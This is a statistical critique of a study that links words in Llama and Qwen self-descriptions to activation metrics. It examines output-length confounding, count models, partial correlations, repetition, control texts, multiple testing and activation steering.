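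The biostatistician Richard Kronmal returned to Pearson's problem in 1993, in *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited*. He advised keeping the original quantities in a regression and including the divisor as a separate variable, to estimate from the data how each quantity depends on it.

### Modelling the count with length as an offset

For word counts, the usual way to do this is a count model. It predicts the number of "mirror" words in run $i$, $W_i$, from the run's length $N_i$ and its activation metric $A_i$:

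$$\log \mathrm{E}[W_i] = \log N_i + b_0 + b_1 A_i.$$

The offset, $\log N_i$, has a fixed coefficient of 1, so a run twice as long should contain twice as many "mirror" words if the metric is the same. The coefficient $b_1$ measures how the word's rate changes with the metric. If the researcher first rescales the metric to have a standard deviation of 1, a $b_1$ of 0.2 means the rate is 22% higher in a run whose metric is one standard deviation higher.

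Four "loop" words in 4,000 tokens and twelve in 12,000 give the same rate, but the longer run gives a more precise estimate of it. A correlation between rates treats the two runs as equally reliable, while a statistical model of the raw counts can account for the difference in precision.

The simplest version assumes that counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Fitted to the five invented runs with the undivided metric, it gives the correct $b_1$ of exactly 0. But real word counts vary much more than a Poisson distribution allows. If the rate of "mirror" words has a coefficient of variation of 0.5 across runs, counts with an average of 71 have a standard deviation of about 36 even when all runs are equally long. Under the Poisson model, it would be about 8. The model's standard errors would therefore be roughly four times too small, and a nonexistent effect could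 appear highly significant. A negative binomial model avoids this by estimating the extra variation from the data.

The offset doesn't make every choice of metric safe. If the researcher puts the metric per 1,000 tokens into the model for the five invented runs, the false connection returns. The offset assumes that counts grow in proportion to length, and in those runs they don't grow at all. One can relax the assumption by estimating the coefficient of $\log N_i$:

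$$\log \mathrm{E}[W_i] = g \log N_i + b_0 + b_1 A_i.$$

A $g$ near 1 supports the offset. It would be above 1 if the "mirror" words started late in the output, and below 1 if the model used most of them early. In the five invented runs, $g$ is close to 0.

Estimating $g$ means holding length constant. Dadfar rejects this for word counts, arguing that deeper self-examination produces longer text. The choice of correction also affects how to interpret the failed replication. *Replication Data* reports that the correlations don't survive a correction for length, while Dadfar's correlation for "mirror" stays at 0.60 after division. Both results could hold even for the same runs, because dividing only the metric, dividing both quantities and modelling the count can give different answers.

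## Whether length should be held constant

Dadfar uses the total number of self-descriptive words in each run and doesn't adjust it for output length. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Some runs involve deeper self-examination than others.
2. Deeper self-examination makes a model write more text.
3. Deeper self-examination also makes it use more self-descriptive words.
4. A researcher who holds length constant therefore removes part of the process under study.

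Dadfar concludes that length is "downstream of the introspective process, not a confound". The same reasoning is correct in many other cases. For example, a study of whether training makes runners faster shouldn't compare only equally fit runners, because training works by making them fitter.

Even if self-examination makes a run longer, length can still confound the relation between the word count and the activation metric. Deleting the second half of a finished 10,000-token run can't change how deeply the model examined itself in the first half, but it lowers both the count of "mirror" words and total low-frequency power. Length therefore affects both totals directly, whatever made the run long. Lag-1 autocorrelation may not change, and cutting each run at several points would show whether it does.

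### Length in a causal diagram

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) uses diagrams to decide when to adjust for a third quantity. An arrow from one quantity to another means that the first may affect the second. If a word is a readout, an arrow runs from the activation metric to the word count. The dispute is about where to place length in the diagram.

If length is a confounder, it affects both the word count and the metric. Comparing runs of equal length then removes the correlation that length produced and leaves any effect of the metric on the word count.

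If length is a mediator, the metric affects length, and length affects the word count. Something in the activations keeps the model writing, and the extra text contains more "mirror" words. Adjusting for length blocks this path, so the adjusted correlation can be zero even though the metric affects the count. Cinelli and colleagues call this overcontrol bias.

Length could also be an effect of both the metric and the vocabulary. A high metric might lead the model to write more, and coining a term like "Self-Reference Loop" might lead it to add explanations. Adjusting for length would then create a correlation between the two even if they were unrelated. Among runs of equal length, those with few "loop" words must have become that long for some other reason, often a high metric. If the word count and the metric are uncorrelated but each correlates at 0.5 with length, their correlation after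 adjustment is −0.33.

Cinelli and colleagues illustrate this with an example from medicine. Overall, smokers' babies have a higher risk of death than non-smokers' babies, but among babies with low birth weight, their risk is lower. Smoking probably doesn't protect them. When a non-smoker's baby has a low birth weight, something else must have caused it, such as a birth defect, which may be more dangerous than smoking.

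Dadfar's own wording fits another causal diagram, in which the depth of self-examination affects both length and how often the self-descriptive word appears. To explain the correlations, depth must also affect the metric. Length is then an imperfect measure of depth, so adjusting for length partly adjusts for depth. If depth correlates at 0.8 with each of the other three quantities, the word's count and the metric correlate at 0.64, and adjusting for length lowers this to 0.39. Dadfar is therefore right that adjustment could understate a real connection. In this diagram, however, the count and the metric correlate only because depth affects both, and length correlates with the metric just as strongly, at 0.64.

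Correlations alone can't show which causal diagram is right. If length fully explains the connection, for example, adjusting for it removes the correlation whether length is a confounder or a mediator. To choose between the diagrams, we need to know how the runs came to differ.

To test the added-information condition for a valid readout, a researcher should adjust for length even if it is a mediator, because anyone with the text can count its tokens. If the metric affects "mirror" only by making runs longer, the token count predicts the metric better than the word does, because chance also affects how often the word appears. The adjusted correlation shows whether the word helps a reader who already knows the length predict the metric, but it may misrepresent the metric's causal effect on the word.

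### Why some runs are longer

Dadfar has no measure of depth independent of the text, so the second and third steps of the argument are assumptions. Several factors other than depth could make one run longer than another.

Chance is the most basic explanation for why some runs are longer than others. The software sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.7, so the same prompt could lead to different outputs. If all 50 runs of a model used one prompt, every difference between them began with a random choice of token. An early choice may settle whether the model writes one line per observation or a paragraph, and models tend to keep a format once they have started it. A run could therefore be long without any deeper process behind it. This doesn't refute Dadfar, because random choices could also lead a model into deeper self-examination.

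The prompt also allows very different amounts of writing. It permits the model to do nothing, and some runs under the deflationary wording consisted of nearly empty observations. Under strong steering, some runs summarised blocks of observations instead of writing out each one. A run of twenty 100-token summaries is 2,000 tokens long, while a run of a thousand separate 12-token observations is 12,000. The second run is six times as long, but a line such as "Pulse: A gentle, rhythmic hum of internal processing emerges" is hardly deeper than a summary. The software also stopped any run that reached 32,000 tokens, so that limit may have determined the length of the longest runs.

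Parts of Dadfar's account also conflict with the second step. Dadfar considers the sparse entries late in a run more revealing about the underlying process than the wordy early ones. The main measure in the steering experiments is the number of introspective words per 1,000 characters, and Dadfar takes the results to mean that steering affects introspection rather than verbosity. If length were part of introspection, dividing by it would remove some of the effect that steering was supposed to produce.

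The steering runs could test the second step directly. If the direction that Dadfar adds to Llama's activations deepens self-examination, steered runs should be longer than unsteered ones, even after excluding runs that got stuck repeating themselves. Dadfar compares the vocabulary of steered and unsteered runs but not their average lengths.

### Partial correlation

A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two quantities after removing the linear effect of a third. To compute it for a word count $W$ and a metric $A$, a researcher fits a straight line that predicts $W$ from length $N$, and another that predicts $A$ from $N$. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets of prediction errors. It can also be calculated from the three ordinary correlations:

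$$r_{WA \cdot N} = \frac{r_{WA} - r_{WN}\, r_{AN}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{WN}^2)(1 - r_{AN}^2)}}.$$

The numerator subtracts the correlation that length alone would produce. Dadfar doesn't report how strongly the counts or metrics correlate with length in these runs, so the values in the two length columns below are assumptions, and the last column is calculated using them.

| Word family and metric | Dadfar's r | Assumed r of word and length | Assumed r of metric and length | Partial correlation |
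|---|---|---|---|---|
| mirror, total low-frequency power | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| mirror, low-frequency power per token | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| resonance, largest norm | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| loop, lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The result for total power is very sensitive to the assumptions. If "mirror" correlated with length at 0.7 instead of 0.8, the partial correlation would be 0.25, and at 0.9 it would be −0.03.

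For power per token, adjusting for length strengthens the correlation, because differences in length had been weakening it. The control words suggest that length correlates with power per token at no more than 0.13. If so, the partial correlation can't fall below 0.59, however strongly "mirror" correlates with length. Dadfar's best result would therefore probably survive the adjustment the paper rejects, unless a few extreme runs hide a stronger relationship between length and the metric.

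Holding length constant would reduce the correlation for "loop" by about a quarter, to 0.32. With 50 runs, a partial correlation of that size has a p-value between 0.02 and 0.03, so it would still be significant, but only just.

Dadfar adjusts for length in only one place, the correlation between "surge" and the largest norm in texts about outside events, and cites the small change as evidence that length didn't produce the correlation. One could defend treating these texts differently, since writing an essay about ocean waves involves no self-examination that could affect its length. But the same calculation is just as easy for the self-descriptive runs, and publishing the adjusted correlations beside the raw ones would let readers apply whichever diagram they find plausible.

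### When length is a poor measure of the confounder

Adjusting for length removes a confounder only to the extent that length measures it. Westfall and Yarkoni's *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (2016) illustrates this problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and their correlation across 120 observations was 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. Adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, in which only 40% of the variation reflected the real temperature, left a highly significant partial correlation of 0.33, which wrongly suggests that ice cream sales are related to drowning apart from the weather.

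When Westfall and Yarkoni repeated the simulation 10,000 times, they found a false connection 92% of the time. More data makes the error more likely, because the leftover correlation is easier to detect in a larger sample. The error is most common when the control is moderately reliable, because a nearly perfect measure removes the confounder and very noisy measures make any correlation hard to detect.

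A program can count tokens exactly, but the token count may still be a noisy measure of the true confounder. That could be the amount of text after the stock sentences about being an AI assistant, the number of items in the list, or how long the model spent repeating itself. The count of "the" adds more noise, so the control words can't fully replace an adjustment for length.

In the earlier example, depth correlated at 0.8 with each of the word count, the metric and length. If the hidden cause is repetition instead of depth, the partial correlation is still 0.39. A correlation that remains after adjusting for length could therefore come from a real connection or from a confounder.

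### Repetition as a common cause

Repetition is the most plausible confounder that length measures badly. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) gave a model a text that repeated the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place" and recorded the probability the model gave to each next token. The probabilities quickly levelled off at values that made further repetition almost certain. Such repetition can inflate a word count. If a repeated sentence of 12 tokens contains "loop" once, 1,200 tokens of repetition add 100 uses of the word, whereas the average Llama run in Dadfar's study had 4.4 words from the "loop" family.

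Repetition also affects activations. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, which covers 23 models from families including Llama and Qwen, the plotted activations moved into a distinct region when repetition began and stayed there. The study didn't measure norms at the layers Dadfar used, so it supports an effect of repetition on activations in general, but not on lag-1 autocorrelation specifically.

Repetition and output length affect each other. A model that can't escape a repeated passage keeps writing, which makes the run longer. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), loops in the older open models GPT-2 and Pythia also get harder to leave the longer the model stays in them, up to a limit, so whether a loop becomes permanent depends on the length of the output and the size of the model. The diagrams that Cinelli and colleagues use don't allow two variables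 to affect each other, so a researcher would have to divide the run into successive stretches and draw arrows from the repetition in one stretch to the text in the next.

Adjusting for length alone can even introduce an error. Suppose the metric makes runs longer but has no other effect on the count of the word, while repetition makes runs longer and also raises the count. Among runs of equal length, those with a low metric are more likely to be repetitive, so they contain more of the word. If each of these effects has a standardised size of 0.5, a regression that adjusts for length gives the metric a false effect of −0.17 on the count.

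Dadfar recognises the problem in the steering experiments, calling word counts in looping text "tautological". Excluding the nine looping runs slightly reduced the estimated effect of steering under the neutral prompt, from 0.65 to 0.62 standard deviations. The same reasoning applies to the 50 unsteered runs behind the correlations, but Dadfar reports no such exclusion for them. A few badly collapsed runs probably can't explain the correlation for "loop", which only falls from 0.44 to 0.38 without outliers, but milder repetition across many runs could.

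A researcher could measure repetition as the share of five-word sequences that have already appeared in the same run, and adjust for both this share and length. This measure would miss some repetition. At low temperatures, the small reasoning model in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* kept returning to the same thoughts without repeating a fixed passage. A model asked for 1,000 observations of one process might well do the same in different words. Detecting this would require comparing the meaning of sentences as well as their wording.

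### Designs with equal length

The simplest way to avoid the dispute is to give every run the same number of tokens. Researchers could cut Dadfar's existing runs at 3,000 tokens, count the self-descriptive words up to that point, and compute the metrics over the same tokens. Length would then be constant, so it couldn't correlate with the word counts or the metrics.

If both the word and the metric affect length, selecting runs that happened to end at similar lengths creates the same false correlation as adjusting for length. Cutting every run at a fixed point avoids this, because the cut-off doesn't depend on what the model wrote.

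Cutting each run at 3,000 tokens leaves fewer words to count. If Llama's runs average 6,000 tokens and "loop" words appear evenly, the first 3,000 tokens contain about two of them, and fewer if they start late. This matters much less for "mirror" because it is common. A budget of 10,000 tokens would give higher counts, but researchers would have to stop the model from ending its answer early, which could push it into repetition. Runs cut at the same length can also be at different points in the task. A run that summarises blocks might reach observation 900 by the cut-off while another reaches observation 150.

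Dividing each run into windows of equal length uses all of the text. With 1,000-token windows, a researcher can compare the word count and the metric in each window, and include the window's position in the run to account for the shift from wordy to sparse observations. A run of 30,000 tokens supplies 30 windows and one of 3,000 supplies three, so the analysis has to give each run its own baseline or the long runs will dominate. Windows from the same run also resemble each other, so 300 windows from 50 runs carry far less information than 300 independent observations. The right window size depends on the metric. A thousand tokens are enough to estimate lag-1 autocorrelation but can't contain a full cycle of a 2,000-token wave, so the test for "mirror" needs longer windows.

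Dadfar expects the proposed comparison of passages with and without "loop" in the same run to distinguish real-time self-monitoring from differences between whole runs. To rule out an effect of the word on later activations, the researcher should measure a passage before the word, such as the 100 tokens ending ten tokens before it. The comparison passage should come from nearby in the same run and be equally repetitive. It should also occupy the same place in a list item, because models often put words like "loop" in headings.

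Such a test could detect fairly small differences. Fifty runs with 4.4 "loop" words each provide about 220 occurrences. An autocorrelation estimated from 100 tokens typically has a chance error of about 0.09, so the difference between two passages has an error of about 0.12. Even if clustering leaves only a third as many independent occurrences, the average difference would have a standard error of about 0.015. A researcher could account for the clusters directly by moving all the "loop" positions in a run forward by the same random number of tokens, wrapping around at the end, and repeating the comparison many times. If the word has no local connection to autocorrelation, the real positions should give differences similar to those from the shifted positions.

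A null result would count against Dadfar's claim that the vocabulary tracks concurrent activations, but a word could still describe a state that lasts for a whole run. If autocorrelation were high throughout one run and low throughout another, "loop" could appear more often in the first without any local difference around the word. Only a comparison between runs with the same number of tokens could detect that.

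## What the comparison text and the steering runs show

Dadfar had both models write about topics other than themselves that call for the same words. For each word family, the model wrote 25 texts on five topics. Llama's "loop" texts covered roller coasters, knitting, music production, feedback systems and highway interchanges. Qwen's "mirror" texts covered lakes, glass and polished metal. Its "expand" texts covered growing cities and inflating balloons, and its "resonance" texts covered bells, guitars and aftershocks. Dadfar then computed the same activation metrics at the same layer as for the self-descriptions.

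| Word family | Words per self-description | Words per outside text | r in self-descriptions | r in outside texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| loop (Llama) | 4.4 | 39 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| surge (Llama) | – | – | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| mirror (Qwen) | 71 | 206 | 0.62 | −0.09 |
| expand (Qwen) | 14 | 16 | 0.58 | −0.14 |
| resonance (Qwen) | 33 | 162 | 0.54 | 0.16 |

Four of the five correlations fall to near zero in the outside texts, although the words are at least as common there. Dadfar concludes that these four are specific to self-examination and that "surge" affects activations in any context.

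### Why longer texts don't rule out length

The result for "loop" is also Dadfar's main reply to the objection about length. The outside texts were substantially longer than the self-descriptions and had nine times as many "loop" words. Dadfar argues that if length produced the correlation, the correlation should appear in those texts too.

Output length can confound a correlation only by varying from run to run, whatever its average. Among eleven-year-olds, for instance, shoe size hardly correlates with reading ability, even though they have bigger feet and read better than younger children. Similarly, if the texts were all long but of similar length, length would produce little correlation between the vocabulary and the activations.

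Suppose the self-descriptions average 6,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 3,000, and the outside texts average 12,000 with a standard deviation of 600. The model uses a meaningless word at random, an average of 4.4 times per self-description and 39 times per outside text. The metric rises by the same amount per token in both sets, with the same random variation, and its correlation with length is 0.7 in the self-descriptions. Length alone then produces a correlation between the word and the metric of 0.51 in the self-descriptions and 0.06 in the outside texts.

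The token counts would show whether the real texts were this uniform, but Dadfar doesn't give them. Dadfar lists the outside texts for Qwen among the public archive's contents but doesn't mention Llama's, which this argument depends on.

The lengths of Qwen's texts may have varied little. Dadfar found a correlation of −0.09 between "mirror" words and power, with a 95% confidence interval whose upper limit is 0.32. If the lengths had a coefficient of variation of 0.5 and correlated at 0.65 with total power, a word as common as "mirror" would correlate with total power at about 0.64, or about 0.43 if some topics led Qwen to use "mirror" words at a much higher rate than others. So either the lengths varied much less than this, or the −0.09 refers to power per token. Dadfar compares it with 0.62, the correlation for total power, but also writes that all spectral results are per token.

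The comparison therefore can't rule out length as a confound, but the control words suggest that length accounts for at most about half of the "loop" correlation. The "mirror" correlation also remains after dividing by token count.

### Testing the difference between two correlations

Dadfar treats a significant correlation in self-descriptions and a non-significant one in outside texts as evidence that the two differ. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, explain why this is an error. In their simulated example, two groups of 20 have almost the same relationship between two variables, but it is significant in only one group. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (2026) examined 200 articles and found that 111 made the same mistake, testing an effect separately in females and males and reading the different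 p-values as a sex difference.

The remedy is to test the difference itself. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *cocor*, a software package for comparing correlations, include Fisher's z test for two independent groups. It first transforms each correlation,

$$z_r = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{1 + r}{1 - r},$$

because the chance error of $z_r$ depends almost entirely on the number of runs. The test statistic is the difference divided by its standard error:

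$$z = \frac{z_{r_1} - z_{r_2}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{n_1 - 3} + \dfrac{1}{n_2 - 3}}}.$$

The following comparison is calculated from Dadfar's correlations and doesn't appear in the study. For "loop", the transformed correlation is 0.472 in the 50 self-descriptions and 0.050 in the 25 outside texts. The standard error of the difference is 0.258, so $z$ is 1.6 and the p-value is about 0.10.

| Word family | 95% interval for r in outside texts | z for the difference | p-value |
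|---|---|---|---|
| loop (Llama) | −0.35 to 0.44 | 1.6 | 0.10 |
| surge (Llama) | 0.27 to 0.80 | −0.9 | 0.39 |
| mirror (Qwen) | −0.47 to 0.32 | 3.2 | 0.002 |
| expand (Qwen) | −0.51 to 0.27 | 3.1 | 0.002 |
| resonance (Qwen) | −0.25 to 0.52 | 1.7 | 0.09 |

The interval for "loop" in outside texts just reaches 0.44, the correlation in self-descriptions. The rank correlations are closer together, at 0.36 and 0.10, and their difference has a p-value of about 0.3. The data are therefore compatible with either a correlation of about 0.3 in both kinds of text or Dadfar's reading, in which the correlation exists only in self-descriptions.

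Dadfar notes that 25 texts give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.53 or more, and that 0.05 is far below this. But that calculation counts against the conclusion, because 25 texts would miss a true correlation of 0.44 about 40% of the time. With 50 outside texts and the same two correlations, the difference for "loop" would have had a p-value of 0.04.

The evidence from Qwen is stronger, but it is robust only for "mirror". Much of the "expand" correlation comes from a few extreme runs, which also distort Fisher's test. Replacing the Pearson correlation of 0.58 for "expand" with the rank correlation of 0.30 raises the p-value for the difference to about 0.09. The same substitution for "mirror" gives a p-value of about 0.005. Dadfar published no rank correlations for Qwen's outside texts, so both checks compare a rank correlation with a Pearson correlation and are only approximate.

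Dadfar also claims, based on the words "resonance" and "surge", that peak activation is processed differently in Qwen and Llama. Both words correlate with the largest norm, but only "surge" keeps a significant correlation in outside texts. The difference between the correlations of 0.60 and 0.16, with 25 texts each, has a p-value of about 0.08, so this contrast is uncertain too.

### Other differences between the two kinds of text

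The relationship between Qwen's use of "mirror" and slow variation in the norm probably does differ depending on whether Qwen is describing itself or lakes. Self-examination is one possible reason, but the texts differed in several ways, and Makin and Orban de Xivry advise that a control condition should differ from the experimental one only in the factor under study.

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when a drug's apparent effect might come from a hidden difference between patients. To check, they may look for the same "effect" on an illness that the drug can't influence. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, explain that such a control must have no causal connection to the factor under study and must be open to the same biases as the original comparison. If it isn't open to those biases, a null result is uninformative, because the bias could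 not have appeared.

The outside texts may fail that second condition. The numbered format of the self-descriptions encourages repetition and a drift from wordy entries to sparse ones, whereas the roller coaster text Dadfar quotes is an ordinary essay. If essays rarely repeat themselves or become sparser, repetition could produce the correlation in self-descriptions but not in the essays. *Negative controls* (2023) also warns that a null result can hide biases that cancel each other.

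Differences between the five topics could produce such a cancellation. Suppose three roller coaster essays contain 40, 44 and 48 "loop" words and have autocorrelations of 0.300, 0.315 and 0.330, while three knitting essays contain 20, 24 and 28 and have autocorrelations of 0.308, 0.323 and 0.338. The word count correlates perfectly with autocorrelation within each topic, but the correlation across all six essays is exactly zero.

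Differences between topics can also create a correlation. Makin and Orban de Xivry show how pooling two groups with different averages can make unrelated variables correlate. Dadfar's texts on electrical surges had a higher average peak norm than those on crowds. If they also had more "surge" words, the topic could account for part of the 0.60 correlation. The two sets of texts differ in much more than the word "surge", so supporting Dadfar's conclusion that the word and its neighbours drive the peak requires comparing texts within the same topic. The p-value of 0.0015 was also calculated as if the 25 texts were independent, although they come in five groups.

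The comparison is evidence against the rival explanation that processing the word "mirror" is enough to change low-frequency power, because texts with 206 such words don't show the change. The evidence is weaker for "loop", because the interval is wide and the word takes different forms. Llama's self-descriptions use it in capitalised names such as "Self-Reference Loop", while the essay has "loops" in the middle of ordinary sentences. These forms can be different tokens, with different activations from the first layer on.

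A closer control would keep the numbered format, as Dadfar's forest runs did, and also record activations. Dadfar couldn't record them in those runs because the models were closed.

### How the choice of pairs affects the evidence

Dadfar corrects nine tests of word-metric pairs with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant results. All nine pass. But the correction covers only those nine tests, and the study mentions at least three other pairs that Dadfar tried and set aside: "pulse" with low-frequency power, "void" with sparsity, and "resonance" with mid-frequency power. Dadfar describes the nine tests as pre-specified but acknowledges not registering the word families in advance, so there is no public record of the plan from before the data existed.

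The nine tests amount to fewer than nine separate findings because "shimmer" and "surge" each appear twice for the steered runs, once with the values from those runs and once with the change from an unsteered run.

The nine tests also omit the natural replication of the Llama result, which would be to correlate "loop" words with autocorrelation in Qwen, even though Qwen uses those words in its self-descriptions. If different pairs are a sign that each model develops its own vocabulary, as Dadfar argues, then a failed replication in the second model supports the theory as well as a successful one would.

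Dadfar gives two accounts of where the word families came from. In one, they came from the study of Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, before any activation data existed. In the other, they are groups of related terms that emerged in the open-weight models' runs. "Mirror" and "expand" aren't among Dadfar's examples of words the three closed models shared, which fits the second account better. Choosing the families from the open-weight text is harmless if it happened before anyone looked at the metrics, but readers can't check whether it did.

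Extra tests alone wouldn't overturn the main results. The correlation for "mirror", with a p-value below 0.0001, would remain significant after correction for several hundred tests. The Pearson correlations for "loop" and "surge" would still pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with all 30 possible Llama pairs included, but their rank correlations, with p-values of 0.009 and 0.016, probably wouldn't.

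Selection is a bigger problem for the claim that the words match the metrics in meaning. A researcher could test this claim by shuffling the word families among the metrics. First, people who haven't seen the data would assign each family to a different metric, and the researcher would average the correlations of the assigned pairs. The researcher would then repeat the calculation for every other possible assignment. Llama's five families and six metrics allow 720 assignments in total. If meaning matters, the original assignment should have a higher average correlation than nearly all of the others.

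Output length can bias even this test. In the invented table below, the words are related to the metrics only through length, so the correlation between a word and a metric is the product of their correlations with length, which are shown in brackets.

| Word | Metric A (0.7) | Metric B (0.4) | Metric C (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common word (0.9) | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Less common word (0.7) | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
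| Rare word (0.5) | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

There are six ways to pair the words with the metrics. The best total, 1.01, comes from pairing them in order, from the most common word and the metric that depends most on length to the least common word and the metric that depends least on it. Dadfar's best pair fits this pattern, since "mirror" is the most common family and total low-frequency power probably depends most on length. The shuffle therefore has to use runs cut to the same length. It also needs more words from Qwen. Dadfar assigns two of that model's three families to the same metric, so there are only three distinct pairings, and even a perfect result would occur by chance one time in three.

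Ordinary words could provide another check. Bots and colleagues describe a method that uses many negative controls to estimate how large an association tends to be when there is no real effect. The researchers who introduced it used 37 controls in one application and 67 in another, compared with Dadfar's ten control words. Suppose the true correlations between a large set of ordinary words and autocorrelation averaged 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Testing the correlation for "loop" against that distribution instead of against zero would raise its p-value from 0.002 to about 0.13.

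In a funding appeal published two days after the paper, *vocabulary activation interpretability*, Dadfar acknowledged that the "loop" and "mirror" pairs might be "flukes" and proposed a pre-registered replication.

### Steering with a direction built from "glint"

Steering, unlike correlations across runs, can show cause and effect, so it matters which effect Dadfar's experiments on Llama established.

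Dadfar derived the steering direction from a single word, "glint", by contrasting Llama's activations for it in passages where the model examined itself with those in passages describing outside objects. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.96 and 0.97 within the two kinds of passage but 0.53 between them. Dadfar infers that the model processes the word differently when it examines itself.

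By layer 5, however, the activation for "glint" already contains information from the words before it, so two sets of passages on different subjects could differ in this way even if neither was about the model. There is no comparison between two descriptive contexts, such as jewellery and the sea. If the similarity between those were also about 0.5, the contrast would provide little evidence about self-examination.

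The direction did transfer to new prompts. Dadfar measured how far the activations for 40 new prompts lay along the direction, and the 20 introspective prompts separated almost completely from the other 20. Their means differed by 4.27 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Only one non-introspective prompt scored as high as the introspective ones. It was about CPU architecture, and Dadfar attributes its score to frequent use of the word "processing". The direction therefore responds at least partly to vocabulary.

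The main steering experiment had 200 runs, 50 with steering and 50 without for each of two prompts. Steering raised the density of introspective words by 20% under the neutral prompt, from 13.84 to 16.59, and by 29% under the deflationary prompt, from 10.50 to 13.55. Across both prompts, the effect was 0.59 standard deviations (p = 0.00006), and the density of mechanical words hardly changed. Another 200 runs in the smaller Llama 8B gave an effect of 0.47 standard deviations. These increases in density are much smaller than the 24-fold increase in introspective content that Dadfar reports for Llama 70B in *vocabulary activation interpretability*.

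The experiment is good evidence that the direction affects which words Llama writes, but it isn't evidence that those words describe Llama's activations. A vector taken from passages of introspective writing might simply push the model towards that style, and the steered runs contain headings such as "Glint", "Flicker" and "Spark".

Dadfar has some evidence against this simpler account. When Llama explained photosynthesis, wrote a recipe or generated code, steering produced at most two introspective words across the three tasks, even at a strength of 4.0. So the vector doesn't force such words into every text. But the model has little reason to write "glint" or "shimmer" in any of these tasks. A diary entry or a description of sunlight on water would be a better test, because such words would suit the style but the model would have no reason to examine itself.

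In Llama 8B, five random directions all produced detached, analytical text, while the real one produced first-person descriptions such as "a slight itch I can't scratch". So not every disturbance produces introspective language. But the result doesn't show whether the real direction represents self-examination or first-person literary prose, since a random direction is very unlikely to resemble one for literary prose. If the direction controlled how much the model examines itself, subtracting it should have reduced introspection, but it didn't. At a strength of −3.0, Llama 8B's output became incoherent and contained 181 invented terms.

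Almost any two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Dadfar's direction is nearly perpendicular to the one that controls refusal of harmful requests, but this is weak evidence for Dadfar's suggestion that it is a separate mechanism. The 9 February 2026 version of the paper called the direction a "self-referential processing circuit", which implies a known mechanism, but the version submitted the next day calls it a direction.

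The wording of the prompt had about twice the effect of steering. Density was 1.17 standard deviations lower under the deflationary prompt than under the neutral one. Dadfar proposes that the model has a "permission gate" that controls how much self-referential content reaches the output. A simpler explanation is that Llama adopts the style its prompt suggests. Under either explanation, word counts from different prompts aren't directly comparable.

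Varying the prompt's wording can also test whether the words are readouts of the activations. If "loop" tracks autocorrelation, a prompt that changes the rate of "loop" words should change autocorrelation to match. If autocorrelation stayed the same, the prompt would explain the change in vocabulary.

### "Shimmer" and the size of the steering vector

Of the results that combine steering with an activation metric, Dadfar treats only the one for "shimmer" words as specific to introspection. Dadfar paired 70 unsteered runs with 70 runs steered at a strength of 2.5. The unsteered runs contained no "shimmer" words. In the steered runs, the count of these words correlated at 0.33 with the standard deviation of the norm. The change in count within each pair correlated at 0.36 with the change in standard deviation, or 0.43 without outliers.

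Dadfar writes that pairing controls for individual differences in verbosity. It does for people, because a talkative person tends to be talkative on both occasions. But all 140 runs here came from the same model, so there are no individual differences to control for. Since "shimmer" was absent from the unsteered runs, the change in the count equals the count in the steered run, and the second correlation mostly repeats the first.

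Most pairs also showed little or no change in "shimmer", so the correlation depends on the minority of runs in which the word appeared. Removing outliers strengthened the correlation, so one or two extreme runs don't account for it. Still, it is closer to a comparison between runs with and without the word than to evidence that the count rises smoothly with variability.

Dadfar takes the result to close a causal loop in which steering makes the norm more variable and greater variability predicts more "shimmer". But steering could cause the variability and the extra "shimmer" separately. A vector built from "glint" might well promote "glimmer" and "flicker", which belong to the "shimmer" family. If the vector affects some runs more than others, the more affected runs would have both more "shimmer" words and different norms, even if variability had no effect on word choice.

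The size of the added vector makes this a serious possibility. At a strength of 2.5, the vector has a length of 2.5. Dadfar reports average peak norms of only about 3 for this layer, and typical norms must be lower, so the vector is about as large as the activations themselves, or larger.

As Aparin and Gaintseva point out, adding a steering vector changes both the direction and the norm of an activation. If $v$ has length 1 and $\theta$ is the angle between it and the activation $h$, the new norm is

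$$\lVert h + \alpha v \rVert = \sqrt{\lVert h \rVert^2 + \alpha^2 + 2 \alpha \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta}.$$

For activations perpendicular to the vector, steering with $\alpha = 2.5$ changes norms of 1 and 3 to 2.7 and 3.9, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 1.2. Steering also makes the norm depend on the activation's angle to the vector. Two activations with norm 2 end up at 2.9 and 3.5 if their values of $\cos\theta$ are −0.2 and 0.2. The variability of the norm after steering therefore partly measures how much the activations vary in their resemblance to the "glint" direction. Text that moves in and out of a glinting, flickering style could score high for this reason. A handful of "shimmer" words among thousands of tokens would not matter by themselves, but a change of style across whole passages might.

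This applies if the norm at layer 5 was recorded after the vector was added. If it was recorded before, the vector could affect the norm only by changing the text, because the vector never reaches the layers below.

A cleaner experiment would change the variability without using the "glint" direction. It would randomly vary the magnitude of Llama's activations from token to token, keep their directions the same, and count "shimmer" words in runs of fixed length. An increase would be much better evidence that the word depends on variability.

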